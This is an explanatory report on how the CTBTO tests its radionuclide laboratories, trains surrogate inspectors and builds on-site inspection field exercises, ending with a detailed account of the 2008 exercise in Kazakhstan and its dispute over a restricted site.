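The Secretariat checks whether the laboratory missed any radionuclides that were present (false negatives) or reported any that were absent (false positives). For the radionuclides that the laboratory found, two further tests compare its reported value with the true one.

The simpler test is the percentage difference. The other is the zeta test, which takes account of how certain the laboratory said it was:

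ζ = (laboratory's value − reference value) / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here u₁ is the uncertainty the laboratory reported and u₂ is the uncertainty of the reference value. *Status and results of Xenon Proficiency Test Exercises*, by Gohla, Inoue and colleagues, gives the limits for xenon tests. The difference must be below 20 percent and ζ must be below 3, whether the laboratory's figure is too high or too low.

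Suppose a sample contains 100 becquerels of a radionuclide, with an uncertainty of 2.

| Laboratory's answer | Difference | ζ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 ± 3 | 10 percent | 2.8 | Passes both tests |
| 110 ± 1 | 10 percent | 4.5 | Fails the zeta test |
| 130 ± 15 | 30 percent | 2.0 | Fails the difference test |

The first two laboratories made the same error, but the second reported too little uncertainty. The third reported its uncertainty honestly, but its figure was still too far off to be useful. A laboratory could try to pass the zeta test by exaggerating its uncertainty, so the Secretariat also checks whether the reported uncertainties are unusual.

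In the xenon scheme, a laboratory gets an A if it passes every test. It gets an A− if only its uncertainties are unacceptable, or if they are acceptable and at least 75 percent of its main results pass the difference and zeta tests. Further failures lead to a B or C. A laboratory gets an F if it misses more than one radionuclide, or the only one in a sample.

### What the published results show

Gohla and colleagues published grades for four trial rounds with xenon samples in 2017 and 2018. Six of the treaty's laboratories took part, along with four outside laboratories that helped the Secretariat test the grading. Some laboratories appear twice in the results, so there are more grades than participants.

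| Round | Participants | Treaty laboratories | Outside laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2017 | 9 | 6 A, 1 A− | 1 A, 2 A−, 1 C, 1 F |
| Second of 2017 | 10 | 6 A, 2 A− | 2 A, 1 B, 2 F |
| First of 2018 | 8 | 3 A, 3 A−, 1 B | 1 A, 1 A−, 1 C, 1 F |
| Second of 2018 | 9 | 8 A | 3 B, 1 F |

Of the 30 grades the treaty laboratories received, 29 were A or A−. Two of the outside laboratories received five Fs between them, so the test was not too easy. None of the treaty laboratories missed a xenon isotope or reported one that was not there. Their most common mistake was getting the amount wrong, although they passed the difference test in 94 percent of cases and the zeta test in 98 percent.

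The rounds tested the measurement of some xenon isotopes much more than others. The published comparisons cover twelve samples with xenon-133, but only one with xenon-133m and none with xenon-135. Xenon-135 loses half its activity every 9.1 hours, and the rules allowed up to eight days for samples to arrive before measurement began. After eight days, its activity would have fallen by a factor of about two million. A laboratory could therefore earn an A without showing it could measure all four of the xenon isotopes that matter for the treaty.

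The xenon tests became formal in 2021. The CTBTO held a xenon round and a particle round in 2025, but its annual report gives no grades for either, and the contractor is not allowed to publish results. The 2017 and 2018 grades were published under numbers instead of laboratory names, so outsiders cannot tell how a particular laboratory performed.

For the particle tests, Rozmaric and colleagues give only an overall pass rate, which was 95 percent of reported results over the past ten years. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as a result. If it means one radionuclide in one sample, a laboratory that reports twelve in a round would have at least one failure in almost half of all rounds, assuming that failures occur at random. A radionuclide that the laboratory missed might not count as a reported result.

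In *Proficiency Test Exercises (PTE)*, Hermanspahn and Gohla (2021) describe identifying which radionuclides are present as one of the critical steps. The signal from one radionuclide can hide or imitate another's, and the statistical methods in standard commercial software ignore this. The Secretariat has tried a modified method on real measurements to help the laboratories improve.

Physical samples also limit what the Secretariat can test. Aviv, Lipshtat and Vaintraub (2019), who work at the Israeli laboratory, point out that the samples are expensive and that radioactive decay and safety rules restrict what they can contain. A computer can simulate the detector's output for almost any scenario at much lower cost. The test programme has done this at least once, in a round described in *Proficiency test for gamma spectroscopic analysis* (Karhu, De Geer and colleagues, 2006). The simulated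 data represented an atmospheric nuclear test and were based on an old measurement of real weapons debris. Such a round tests the analysts' judgment but not their detector or their handling of samples.

### What happens after a poor grade

Under the tender, each laboratory can comment on a preliminary report before the final version. This protects laboratories from the contractor's mistakes, since an unevenly prepared or contaminated sample could make a good laboratory look bad. The contractor must answer questions about the samples, and the CTBTO can refuse to pay for a contaminated one.

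If the laboratory is at fault, the Secretariat can require corrective action, revalidation or both. It can also stop sending station samples to the laboratory, according to *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme* by Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues. The laboratory then loses paid work, and the network does not rely on its measurements while the problem remains.

### Whether laboratories take extra care

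The laboratories know when they are taking a proficiency test, so they may give the sample to their best analyst, measure it for longer or check the report an extra time. A good grade therefore shows what a laboratory can do, but its everyday work could be worse.

The Secretariat has some evidence about the laboratories' everyday work because it also sends them ordinary samples from the stations. It tried this in 2002 and 2003 and has done it routinely since 2004, according to *The Radionuclide Network Quality Control Programme* (Nava, Elmgren and colleagues, 2017). Each certified station typically sends a certified laboratory one sample every three months. The Secretariat chooses the sample and the laboratory largely at random, although it gives priority to samples with man-made radionuclides. The state hosting the station may rule out up to a quarter of the certified laboratories, currently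 three of the 14. Some states may want this option because Russia's defence ministry and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment each run one of the laboratories.

The Secretariat compares the station's figure for beryllium-7, a natural radionuclide present in practically every sample, with the laboratory's figure, again using the percentage difference and the zeta test. In 2023 and 2024, 86.6 percent of 483 routine samples agreed, 5.2 percent were questionable and 8.2 percent disagreed. That is better than the programme's overall record since 2006, in which 72.8 percent of 3,700 samples agreed.

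These comparisons can reveal faults. One station's results were 17.5 percent below the laboratory's in November 2023 and 18.9 percent below in March 2024. Both differences were under 20 percent, but the zeta scores were above 4. The station's operator had calibrated the detector in 2022. After a new calibration with help from the Secretariat's experts, the results agreed again.

The programme's main purpose is to check the stations, however, and it uses the laboratory's figure as the reference. Since each routine sample goes to only one laboratory, a single disagreement does not show whether the station or the laboratory is wrong. Over time, a careless laboratory would probably stand out by disagreeing with many stations. On average, each laboratory analysed about 35 of these samples in 2023 and 2024, which is enough to reveal a large and persistent error but not an occasional lapse. Because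 the comparison uses beryllium-7, which is easy to detect, it is a weak test of whether the analysts would notice a faint trace of a nuclear explosion.

When a station finds several radionuclides that could come from an explosion, the operator cuts the sample in half and sends one half to the nearest laboratory and the other to a laboratory chosen at random. The Secretariat sometimes treats an ordinary sample this way for practice. Only 15 results came from such samples in 2023 and 2024, and a third disagreed with the station's figure. Nizamska and colleagues note that the radioactivity may not be evenly distributed between the halves, so even good laboratories can get different answers.

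The Secretariat could run a stricter check by disguising a prepared sample as a routine one. Neither Nizamska and colleagues nor Rozmaric and colleagues describe such a test. It would be hard to arrange, because the Secretariat selects routine samples only after the data centre has released the station's own measurement, which signatories can see. A laboratory that looked up the measurement might notice that the sample did not match it, unless the Secretariat had also planted false data.

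## How inspectors are trained and how a field exercise is built

A field exercise imitates an on-site inspection, so its organizers start from the treaty's rules for a real one. Under those rules, inspectors have a large area to cover, little time and limited control over where they go. The CTBTO has no permanent inspectorate, so it would also have to assemble a team within days.

### The deadlines

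Any member state could request an inspection, based on data from the monitoring stations, its own technical means (such as satellites) or both. The deadlines below come from Article IV of the treaty, as published by the Centre for International Law, and from the treaty's Protocol, as published by Justice Canada. The Protocol contains most of the detailed rules.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The head of the organization, the Director-General, passes the request to the suspected state |
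| 72 hours after the Director-General asks for an explanation | The suspected state must provide one |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council must decide; approval takes at least 30 of its 51 votes |
| 6 days after the request | The team must reach the point of entry, where it enters the country |
| 72 hours after arrival | The team must have started work in the inspection area |
| 25 days after approval | The team must have sent the Council a progress report |
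| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the team starts work nine days after the request. Its progress report is due 25 days after the Council approves the inspection, which leaves only 20 days of work before the deadline. An inspection can last up to 130 days, including an extension. The treaty lets the team request an extension whenever it considers the extra time essential, although the CTBTO's 2009 brochure *On-site inspections* mentions one only for cases that require drilling.

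Starting an inspection is harder than continuing one. After the progress report, an inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members, at least 26, vote within 72 hours to stop it. If 25 members supported an inspection and the other 26 abstained, the Council could not approve a new one, but one already under way would continue.

The team may have at most 40 members in the country at any one time, except during drilling, and none may be a citizen of the requesting or inspected state. The inspection area must be continuous and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. It may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Berlin.

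### What the inspected state can keep closed

The inspected state must help the team and try to show that it has complied with the treaty, but it may protect secrets unrelated to a nuclear explosion. The two sides negotiate limits on what inspectors can visit and see, an arrangement known as managed access.

The inspected state can cover equipment, keep photographs that show sensitive sites, and restrict radiation measurements to show only whether relevant substances are present. Its representatives may accompany the inspectors everywhere and receive copies of their data. It can also declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, or 5 percent of the largest possible inspection area. Inspectors may work up to the boundary of such a site and look at its open spaces from there.

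A borehole would easily fit inside four square kilometres, so a state could try to hide a test by restricting access to an area that size. Inspectors can ask to enter if they show that they cannot do the necessary work from outside, but the state makes the final decision. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. The inspection report must describe how much access the state gave, so other governments would learn of a refusal.

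### How the team narrows the search

Forty people cannot examine 1,000 square kilometres closely, because covering the whole area in 20 days would mean searching 50 square kilometres a day. They therefore start with methods that cover a lot of ground and save the slower ones for places that look suspicious. The Protocol requires much of this order.

| Stage | Permission needed | Methods |
|---|---|---|
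| First period, up to 25 days after approval | The Council's approval of the inspection | Visual search, photography, radiation measurements, environmental samples and monitoring for aftershocks |
| Continuation period | None, unless a Council majority votes to stop | Also ground-penetrating radar, magnetic and gravity mapping, electrical measurements and seismic surveys that send vibrations into the ground |
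| Drilling | A separate vote by a Council majority | Radioactive samples from deep underground |

The team begins with an overflight to get a general picture of the area. It may fly for up to 12 hours in total, and the inspectors can take only binoculars, cameras and location-finding equipment. Later flights may carry radiation detectors, but they require the inspected state's agreement. A state could slow the search considerably by refusing, because the team would then have to do its radiation survey on the ground.

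Meanwhile, other inspectors set out seismometers to detect aftershocks. An underground nuclear explosion creates a cavity, and the surrounding rock can produce small tremors as it collapses. The team can use the locations of these tremors to decide where to look next. But the tremors become less frequent with time, and some radioactive traces decay quickly. ElGabry (2025), in *Broadening the Impact of OSI Exercises and Field Tests*, concludes that inspectors must be in place within days to catch such signals.

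In the continuation period, the team looks for a cavity or equipment left from a test. Radar can locate buried objects, magnetic mapping can reveal iron, and electrical measurements can show metal or disturbed ground. An old mine or buried scrap could produce similar readings, so the case for a nuclear test is stronger if several methods point to the same spot.

Drilling could provide the most conclusive evidence, because fresh radioactive material from a cavity would be very hard to explain away. But each hole costs several million dollars, according to Arms Control Today's eyewitness report on the 2008 exercise, *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*. Drilling is also the method with the least practice behind it. Neither the 2008 nor the 2014 exercise included it. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik, who helped plan the Namibia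 exercise as members of the Secretariat, lists drilling as available there only as a concept.

### Why the CTBTO relies on a roster

The treaty's negotiators expected inspections to be rare, so they decided against a permanent inspectorate. The CTBTO would instead call on a list of experts from its member states and its own staff. The CTBTO's *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors* contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which both have permanent inspectorates.

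Under the Protocol, states must nominate their experts within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the Secretariat circulates the first list within 60 days. Each state then has 30 days to reject anyone on the list without giving a reason. A rejected person cannot take part in inspections on that state's territory. The list could therefore take about three months to settle. A state may also object to an inspector later, but it cannot remove members of a team once it has been told the team is coming.

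The roster has to be much larger than 40, because nationality rules out some inspectors, states may reject others, and each search needs a particular mix of skills. Three training cycles produced a roster of about 170 surrogate inspectors, according to the CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*. Inspectors stay on the roster only while their government keeps nominating them, their skills are current, and they are physically fit.

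A roster costs less than a permanent staff, but its members presumably have other jobs and may not be free at short notice. The exercises of 2012 to 2014 did little to test whether inspectors could be assembled quickly. In April 2012 the Secretariat rehearsed the launch of an inspection, but it called up outside experts and arranged their travel only to a limited extent. According to *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013), which records a review of that exercise, the organizers did not plan to include the full launch phase in 2014 either.

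### What the training contains

Signatories called for an inspector training programme in the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). The Secretariat started work on the programme in early 1997. At first it trained candidates in cycles, each with a fixed group. The CTBTO's *Information and guidance for candidates for the 3rd OSI training cycle* describes the plan for the third cycle, which began in 2016 and offered 50 places.

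| Block | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 5 weeks | Introductory course, health and safety, visual search and radiation methods, setting up and supporting a field operation |
| Advanced | 10 weeks of courses, of which each trainee took about 6 at most | A three-week general course and specialist courses, for example in seismic methods or overflights |
| Leadership and field practice | 3 weeks | One week on leadership and soft skills, two weeks in the field |

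Candidates needed relevant expertise, fieldwork experience, good working English and a doctor's confirmation that they were fit. Their government also had to nominate them to the CTBTO through its diplomatic mission. The Secretariat chose among the nominees, considering expertise and geographical and gender balance. It expected the cycle to take about three and a half years, but did not finish it until 2021.

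The current programme is continuous, so new trainees can join partway through and experienced inspectors can return for refresher courses. The CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme* describes two of the programme's courses, held in Austria in late 2023. In table-top exercises, which are role plays without fieldwork, trainees practised negotiating their entry into a country and their access to sites.

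Each course ended with a short field exercise. The trainees received a scenario, planned a mission, chose their equipment and navigated to set points. They collected samples and negotiated with an instructor who played the inspected state's representative. On the health and safety course, they also went through decontamination, handed in their samples and memory sticks, and reported what they had found. The instructors used glow-in-the-dark powder to simulate radioactive contamination, so a lamp showed whether a trainee had picked any up.

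Team leaders need further skills because they write the reports and conduct the main negotiations. In June 2025, 13 trainees from ten states took a four-day course on both, according to the CTBTO's *Strengthening On-site Inspection Leadership*. They drafted the reports that the treaty requires and practised presenting their findings to people playing the inspected state's representatives.

### Whether an inspector can fail

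The Protocol allows only "qualified inspectors" to carry out an inspection and requires them to be trained, but it does not mention an examination. The 1996 resolution left the procedures for training and qualification to the operational manual for inspections, which is still a draft.

To join the roster after the third cycle, a candidate had to "participate successfully" in it. The guidance for candidates does not define success or mention a final examination. The CTBTO's *Note Verbale Third OSI Training Cycle* (2016), the letter inviting governments to nominate people, states that those who completed the cycle would join the roster.

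Trainees take some tests. Before a course in April 2025, the CTBTO required them to complete online modules and an assessment. *Enhancing On-Site Inspection Training through Online and Computer-Based Training*, by Gonzalez, Solomons and Wangari, describes an annual refresher. An inspector has the status "pending refresher" until showing competence in the assigned tasks, so the training staff can hold someone back.

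But there is no public pass mark for the refresher or for the training as a whole, and no public count of how many people have failed. Gonzalez and colleagues report that trainees rated the online tools an average of 4.65 out of 5 for effectiveness. This shows that trainees like the training, but it doesn't measure whether they could find evidence of a nuclear test.

The CTBTO's radionuclide laboratories face a much clearer standard than its inspectors do, because the Secretariat grades the laboratories on proficiency tests. One reason may be that governments nominate the inspectors and might resent seeing their candidates fail. Inspectors also work in large teams, where colleagues can catch mistakes. Designers of a system for AI auditors could borrow from the CTBTO's courses, but would have to look elsewhere for a published standard of individual competence.

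### Who takes part in a field exercise

Summers and Bramnik describe the aim of an integrated field exercise in 2026 as assessing the current ability to carry out an inspection and finding what needs more work. The exercise does not grade individual inspectors. Summers and Bramnik expected about 250 participants, around a third from the Secretariat.

| Group | What it does |
|---|---|
| Scenario task force | Invents the suspicious event and the evidence for it |
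| Control team | Runs the exercise and introduces injects, which are planned events, objects or artificial data |
| Inspected-state team | Plays the government of the fictional state, accompanies the inspectors and negotiates access |
| Inspection team | Searches the area and reports its findings |
| Evaluators | Observe the exercise and report on how well the system worked |

The Secretariat invited outside experts from selected signatory states to form the scenario task force for Namibia. They had to write a scientifically credible scenario that would give inspectors a reason to use many techniques. They were due to visit the area in October 2025 to choose sites. Other experts would then review the scenario before it became final. This review is valuable because a mistake in the scenario, such as a radioactive gas that appears too early, could mislead inspectors who are doing everything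 right.

The task force invents the true answer, so it must know it. The controllers need to know at least enough of it to supply artificial results that fit. The inspectors must not know it, or the search would be pointless. Summers and Bramnik do not say whether the inspected-state team and the evaluators know. People playing a guilty government would probably have to know what they were hiding, and an evaluator needs the answer at some stage to judge whether the inspectors reached the right conclusion.

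The exercise also needs agreed rules, but states have not finished the real manual. Its draft had reached 766 pages by 2005, with many points still in dispute. For the 2008 exercise, Working Group B approved a 174-page test manual. States that accepted the test manual for the exercise kept their objections to the real one.

### Props, artificial data and injects

The organizers cannot set off a nuclear explosion for practice, so they have to create the evidence. Some of it is physical. In 2008, for example, inspectors found an orange trailer and tent with no obvious purpose in a remote spot. Such props realistically test a visual search because inspectors have to notice them and decide whether they matter.

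Radioactive evidence is harder to stage. The inspectors may collect a real sample and follow all the handling procedures, but the controllers then replace the result with an invented one. They did this in 2008, partly because the host country did not allow air samples to be analyzed. Like the laboratory test with simulated data, this method tests how people interpret a result but not whether their instruments would have detected anything.

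The invented data also have to agree with the real data. If the controllers report radioactive xenon at one place, inspectors may take more samples nearby and compare the results with the wind and the local geology, so the controllers need a plausible result for each new sample. Arms Control Today reports that combining real and artificial data caused difficulties in 2008.

The task is harder still because the inspectors decide for themselves where to go, which the organizers call free play. Summers and Bramnik write that planners cope by preparing a model timeline that predicts what the inspectors will do and when, so that the right data are ready. The planners also prepare injects, which are events introduced to speed the team up, disrupt it or steer it elsewhere.

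If inspectors never went near the important sites, 250 people might spend weeks in the field without testing half the techniques. Controllers can prevent this with an inject that steers the team toward those sites, but each time they do, the result depends less on the inspectors' own judgment. To assess how well the inspectors searched, an evaluator has to separate what they found on their own from what they found after being steered.

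ElGabry, who works at Egypt's national data centre, argues that exercises show inspectors can find evidence if they need to, but the exercises show this only for the kind of evidence the organizers provide. The organizers want the inspectors to have something to find, while a real violator would choose the site and method to leave as little evidence as possible.

### From single techniques to a full exercise

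A full exercise is expensive and complicated, so the CTBTO first practises the parts separately. Table-top role plays cost the least. Field exercises with one or a few techniques come next, and the CTBTO's 2009 brochure lists seven of these before the first integrated exercise.

| Exercise | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 1999 | Visual search and seismic techniques |
| Austria, 2000 | Aftershock monitoring |
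| Kazakhstan, 2002 | Techniques of the first inspection period |
| Slovakia, 2004 | Improved aftershock monitoring |
| Kazakhstan, 2005 | Overflights and radiation monitoring |
| Croatia, 2006 | Logistics, especially setting up and running a base |
| Ukraine, 2007 | Procedures for radiation measurements |

The exercise in Austria followed an earthquake south of Vienna, so the inspectors could practise on real aftershocks and did not need artificial data.

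After 2008, the CTBTO added build-up exercises, which each rehearse one or two phases of an inspection. Working Group B had asked for a plan to prepare for the next integrated exercise, and the Secretariat proposed four stages, ending with the full exercise in 2014. All the build-up exercises used the same scenario.

The first, in April 2012, covered the launch and took place mostly in offices. Controllers simulated the Executive Council's decisions. The staff packed and certified equipment, went through team selection and wrote an initial inspection plan.

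The second exercise took place in September 2012 and covered the beginning and end of an inspection but not the search. More than 90 people took part over seven working days, with 65 tonnes of equipment and 17 tents. Participants practised entering the country, checking equipment and setting up a base, and they had to deal with a press conference that the organisers had added to the scenario. But they could not fully test how a team would write up its findings, because nobody had taken any measurements.

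The organizers planned the third for May and June 2013 to fill this gap, with 12 days of inspection work. They wanted the inspectors to choose equipment because the search required it, not to show that the equipment worked. This left about 18 months to correct any problems before the full exercise.

The CTBTO used the same approach before Namibia. In June 2024, nearly 200 people from more than 40 countries rehearsed the continuation period in the mountains of Hungary, as ElGabry reports. They took about 100 tonnes of equipment and searched 382 square kilometres, a little over a third of the treaty's limit. They also tested new mapping software that combines the team's data and helps plan its next missions.

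Build-up exercises make it easier to find the cause of a problem. If a team in a full exercise misses an important site, the reason could be bad equipment, a late start, a poor plan or an uncooperative host. A smaller exercise leaves fewer possible explanations. But some problems appear only when the parts come together, for example when a dispute over access delays a measurement that another group is waiting for.

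### From findings to an action plan

Evaluators get part of their evidence by watching the exercise. In 2008 an evaluation team of ten outside experts and Secretariat staff monitored the work and reported its conclusions to Working Group B. The plans for Namibia also included external evaluators, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Outsiders are important because the Secretariat organizes the exercise, supplies many of its participants and has an interest in a good result.

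After the two exercises of 2012, the Secretariat also gathered participants' own accounts at a five-day workshop for 83 people, including its own staff and representatives of 19 signatory states. They reviewed how each phase had been prepared and conducted, and discussed what had gone well and badly. Smaller groups looked at particular technologies and made recommendations for the next exercise.

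Workshop participants concluded that logistics, administration and planning had improved considerably since 2008, but that equipment checks at the base and health and safety needed more attention. Many of them had taken part in the exercises, so they knew the details well but were partly judging their own work.

The Secretariat also tracks what each exercise covered. Summers and Bramnik list 17 techniques and classify each as fully, partly or not exercised in 2008 and 2014. Such a list shows gaps in coverage, but it measures activity more than success, because a team can use a technique "fully" and still overlook the evidence.

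The 2012 workshop grouped its findings into lessons from the exercises so far, proposals for the next ones, and issues for Working Group B. The Secretariat can correct a packing list or an internal procedure itself, but needs the signatories' agreement to change the draft manual. John Walker, a British expert who led the inspected-state team in 2008, said afterwards that the challenge was to make sure the lessons were "valid, learned, and embedded".

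Larger changes go into an action plan, which sets out several years of work on inspections. One such plan, for 2016 to 2019, followed the exercise in Jordan. Working Group B endorsed a proposal to train 50 more surrogate inspectors, the Secretariat asked governments for candidates in 2016, and the third training cycle began. Other projects under such plans have dealt with the exercises themselves, including guidance on managing them.

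The next integrated exercise then tests whether the changes work together. The objectives for Namibia included evaluating progress since 2015 and confirming that inspectors could still do what they had been able to do before. But twelve years passed between the exercises in Jordan and Namibia. The Secretariat could test some improvements sooner, in Hungary and on training courses, but others had to wait until Namibia for a full trial.

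## The 2008 field exercise in Kazakhstan

The first integrated field exercise took place in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union conducted 456 nuclear tests between 1949 and 1989. Surrogate inspectors had to find out whether a fictional state called Arcania had secretly conducted another test. In the scenario it had not, and the inspectors found no proof that it had. A careless team would also have found no proof, so the other things the inspectors noticed during the search are better evidence of how well they did.

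### The accusation against Arcania

In the scenario, monitoring stations recorded an event of magnitude 4.05 on 22 August 2008, and the data centre in Vienna located it in Arcania's old test site. Arcania claimed to have closed the site in 1989 and blamed a shallow earthquake about 20 kilometres from that location. Its neighbour and rival, Fiducia, requested an inspection. *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania*, an eyewitness account (Johnson, 2008), reports that Fiducia had also noticed more military activity near the site and detected caesium-137 a few days after the event.

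The caesium was weaker evidence than it sounds because, although nuclear explosions produce it, it lasts for decades. It was among the three man-made or treaty-relevant substances that monitoring stations detected most often in 2009. The CTBTO (2010) attributes the detections of all three mainly to cosmic radiation, stirred-up fallout from the Chernobyl accident and old atmospheric tests. Wind could stir up caesium near a former test site at any time.

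In the exercise's scenario, the Executive Council approved the inspection on 27 August. Arcania refused to admit Fiducia's observer.

### A short inspection of a large area

About 200 people took part. Arms Control Today reports that the exercise cost the Secretariat about $6 million, and that the European Union contributed around $900,000 and eight states provided equipment. Tibor Tóth, then head of the Secretariat, told the signatories that the preparations had taken three years and involved about a third of his staff over six months. American diplomats reported his remarks in a leaked cable of September 2009, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

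Accounts give different numbers of inspectors because the team changed during the exercise. The CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* gives a total of 49 members, but never more than 40 in the field at once, which is the treaty's limit. Johnson counted 39 in the first week.

The inspection area measured 25 by 40 kilometres, the largest the treaty allows, but the organizers cut the inspection to 23 days instead of the treaty's 60, with fieldwork on 17 of them. Kazakhstan limited fieldwork to six hours a day for safety reasons, and the area had almost no roads. The CTBTO (2009) reports a total of 353 hours of inspection activities. One group working six hours on each of the 17 days would have worked only 102 hours, so the total presumably combines the hours of three or four groups.

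| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 August | A chartered aircraft takes the equipment to Almaty |
| 22 August | The fictional event occurs |
| 27 August | The fictional Executive Council approves the inspection |
| 1 September | The team presents its mandate to Arcania in Almaty |
| 4 to 12 September | First period of the inspection |
| 14 to 22 September | Continuation period |

The 50 tonnes of equipment left for Kazakhstan four days before the event the team was to investigate. The exercise therefore did not test whether the CTBTO could get people and equipment into a country within six days of a surprise request.

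The team travelled 22 hours by train from Almaty and another seven by road. Arcania's equipment specialist began checking the containers after dark and kept finding broken seals, which meant more checks the next day. Rain and strong wind then grounded the helicopter, and the team lost several days of overflights when it most needed a general picture of the area.

### What the team found

In the first period, the inspectors searched by eye, measured radiation and set out 28 small groups of seismometers to detect aftershocks. Their progress report of 12 September listed several suspicious things: trucks and trailers near a borehole where nobody was building anything, a scraped patch of ground, a new-looking concrete platform about four metres across covering another borehole, and an orange trailer and tent in a remote spot.

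The organizers had planted about a dozen such clues, and the inspectors found most of them by the end. But they could not tell whether the clues formed a pattern, and the seismic data did not show where the original event had occurred. The inspectors picked three areas for closer study and refused to rule out some others, which annoyed the Arcanian officials.

In the continuation period, the team used ground-penetrating radar, electrical measurements and magnetic mapping from the air and on foot. It did not drill, map gravity or send vibrations into the ground.

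The inspection area contained about 30 boreholes from old nuclear tests, and the instruments picked up changes that the explosions had left underground more than 20 years earlier. This is good evidence that the methods can detect the effects of a real test, but the trial was not blind, because everyone knew that the Soviet Union had tested weapons there.

On 10 and 11 September, the seismometers detected and located several small explosions at the edge of the area, apparently set off by local people with only kilograms of explosive. The organizers had not planned these blasts and the team had no warning of them, so the detections are better evidence of the network's sensitivity than a staged demonstration would have been.

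### Which results were invented

The sample evidence was much less realistic. Arms Control Today reports that the Kazakh hosts, possibly with the backing of the site's former Russian operators, did not let inspectors take soil samples. The inspectors could collect air samples but not analyze them. They practised the procedures, and the controllers made up the results.

Accounts of the sampling do not fully agree. A photograph in the CTBTO's 2009 brochure shows inspectors collecting soil, perhaps only for practice. The CTBTO also reports that the team analyzed one gas, argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. Inspectors drilled holes a metre deep, pumped air from the soil into plastic bags and took it to a mobile detector at the base. No one had tried this in an inspection exercise before.

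Wang Jun, the Secretariat official who led the inspection team, said afterwards that the team would have found relevant radioactive substances if there had been any. The exercise supports part of this claim. The team's radiation surveys matched a survey made just before the exercise, so its instruments could measure the radioactivity already at the site. But there was no fresh debris, so the exercise could not show whether the team would have noticed a faint trace of a new explosion among the debris of hundreds of old ones.

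### Why "no proof" was the right finding

Arcania had been secretly preparing a nuclear test when a natural earthquake drew the world's attention to the site. The orange trailer was to house the instruments that would control the test, the tent covered the borehole, and a trench between them was for the cables.

None of this broke the treaty, which bans explosions but not preparations for them. The negotiators had considered a ban on preparations too difficult. The inspectors' task was to look for evidence of an explosion. There had been no explosion, so they were right to report that they had found no evidence of one.

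Wang explained that the team's final document gave factual findings and raw data but no judgment on what had caused the event. Arcania's representative signed to acknowledge the document, not to accept its contents. Governments would then draw their own conclusions.

The CTBTO overstated the inspectors' evidence in its publicity. Its web account says an earthquake was the most probable cause, and its brochure says the inspection "confirmed" Arcania's explanation. *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* (Johnson, 2008) reports that by the second week the inspectors had detected no aftershocks that would fit an earthquake. The earthquake was apparently invented for the exercise, so seismometers could not have recorded its aftershocks. The inspectors would have needed artificial seismic data to test Arcania's story.

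Before the exercise, Tóth said that "what counts is to show the world" that verification works, according to *Final preparations for major CTBT inspection exercise* (2008). Afterwards, the CTBTO announced "further proof" of this in *Integrated on-site inspection exercise in Kazakhstan reaches a successful conclusion*. But the scenario contained no explosion to find, so the exercise could only show whether the inspectors would raise a false alarm. The CTBTO would have to hide an explosion in the scenario to learn whether its inspectors could miss one.

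### The dispute over the restricted site

The trailer and tent stood in an area that Arcania had kept closed since the start of the inspection. The long argument over this area shows how managed access can work when the inspected state is difficult.

It began on 1 September, when the team presented its plan for the first few days. Arcania declared a no-fly zone and several restricted areas, and argued that the treaty required it to permit only one overflight. It said the area with the trailer was unsafe because of work to clear unexploded ammunition from an old firing range. That area was also inside the no-fly zone, so the inspectors could not see it from the air.

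By 10 September, after several rounds of negotiation, Arcania had allowed flights over the no-fly zone to measure radiation. The inspectors had to leave their cameras and binoculars behind. At one point there was talk of putting blinds on the helicopter's windows.

On 15 September, Arcania announced that the clearance work was finished and let the inspectors into part of the area. At the same time, it declared a restricted-access site of two by two kilometres, the maximum size for one site. John Walker, who led the Arcanian team, cited national security. He also restricted where inspectors could go outside the site, setting a 500-metre limit on three sides and allowing only certain approach routes.

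Wang accepted that Arcania could declare the site but not that it could control movement around it. The treaty's Protocol supports his position, because it lets inspectors work up to the site's boundary. Walker told him to "take it or leave it", saying he had strict orders from Arcania's defence department. Wang replied that this violated the treaty and announced that the inspectors would pack up the next day.

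That evening Wang spoke by teleconference with someone playing the CTBTO's Director-General. He then met Walker privately and proposed using radiation detectors on an extra flight over the restricted site. Walker agreed, and the inspection continued.

The compromise worked because the inspectors wanted to know whether there was radioactivity that might come from an explosion, while Arcania wanted to hide what the trailer was for. Measuring radiation from the air could help the inspectors without revealing much about the trailer's purpose. However, finding no such radioactivity would not rule out a nuclear test, because an underground test does not always release radioactive material.

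Wang kept pressing, and on 21 September, the day before fieldwork ended, Walker took him into the site. Wang asked for a soil sample near the trailer. Walker would not let him approach, collected the soil himself and handed it over. In a real inspection, a clean result from this sample would mean little, since the suspected state had chosen the soil.

Arcania had kept inspectors away from the trailer for almost the whole inspection without ever refusing to negotiate. Each concession was reasonable on its own, but the delays were a serious problem for a team with only 17 days of fieldwork. Wang's threat to leave put pressure on Arcania, but if he had carried it out, the team would have lost its last week of work and Arcania would have kept its secret.

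### The quarrel over the scenario

Wang called the scenario "very dubious". The organizers had told his team to look for signs of an underground explosion but then built the story around preparations for one, which the verification system is not designed to detect. He also pointed out that most nuclear-armed states still maintain their test sites, so inspectors could find similar equipment there even if nobody was about to use it.

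Walker defended the scenario. He argued that there might be nothing to find in a real inspection, and the team would still have to search the whole area, identify anything suspicious and work out whether it mattered. He considered "red herrings" a fair part of the test.

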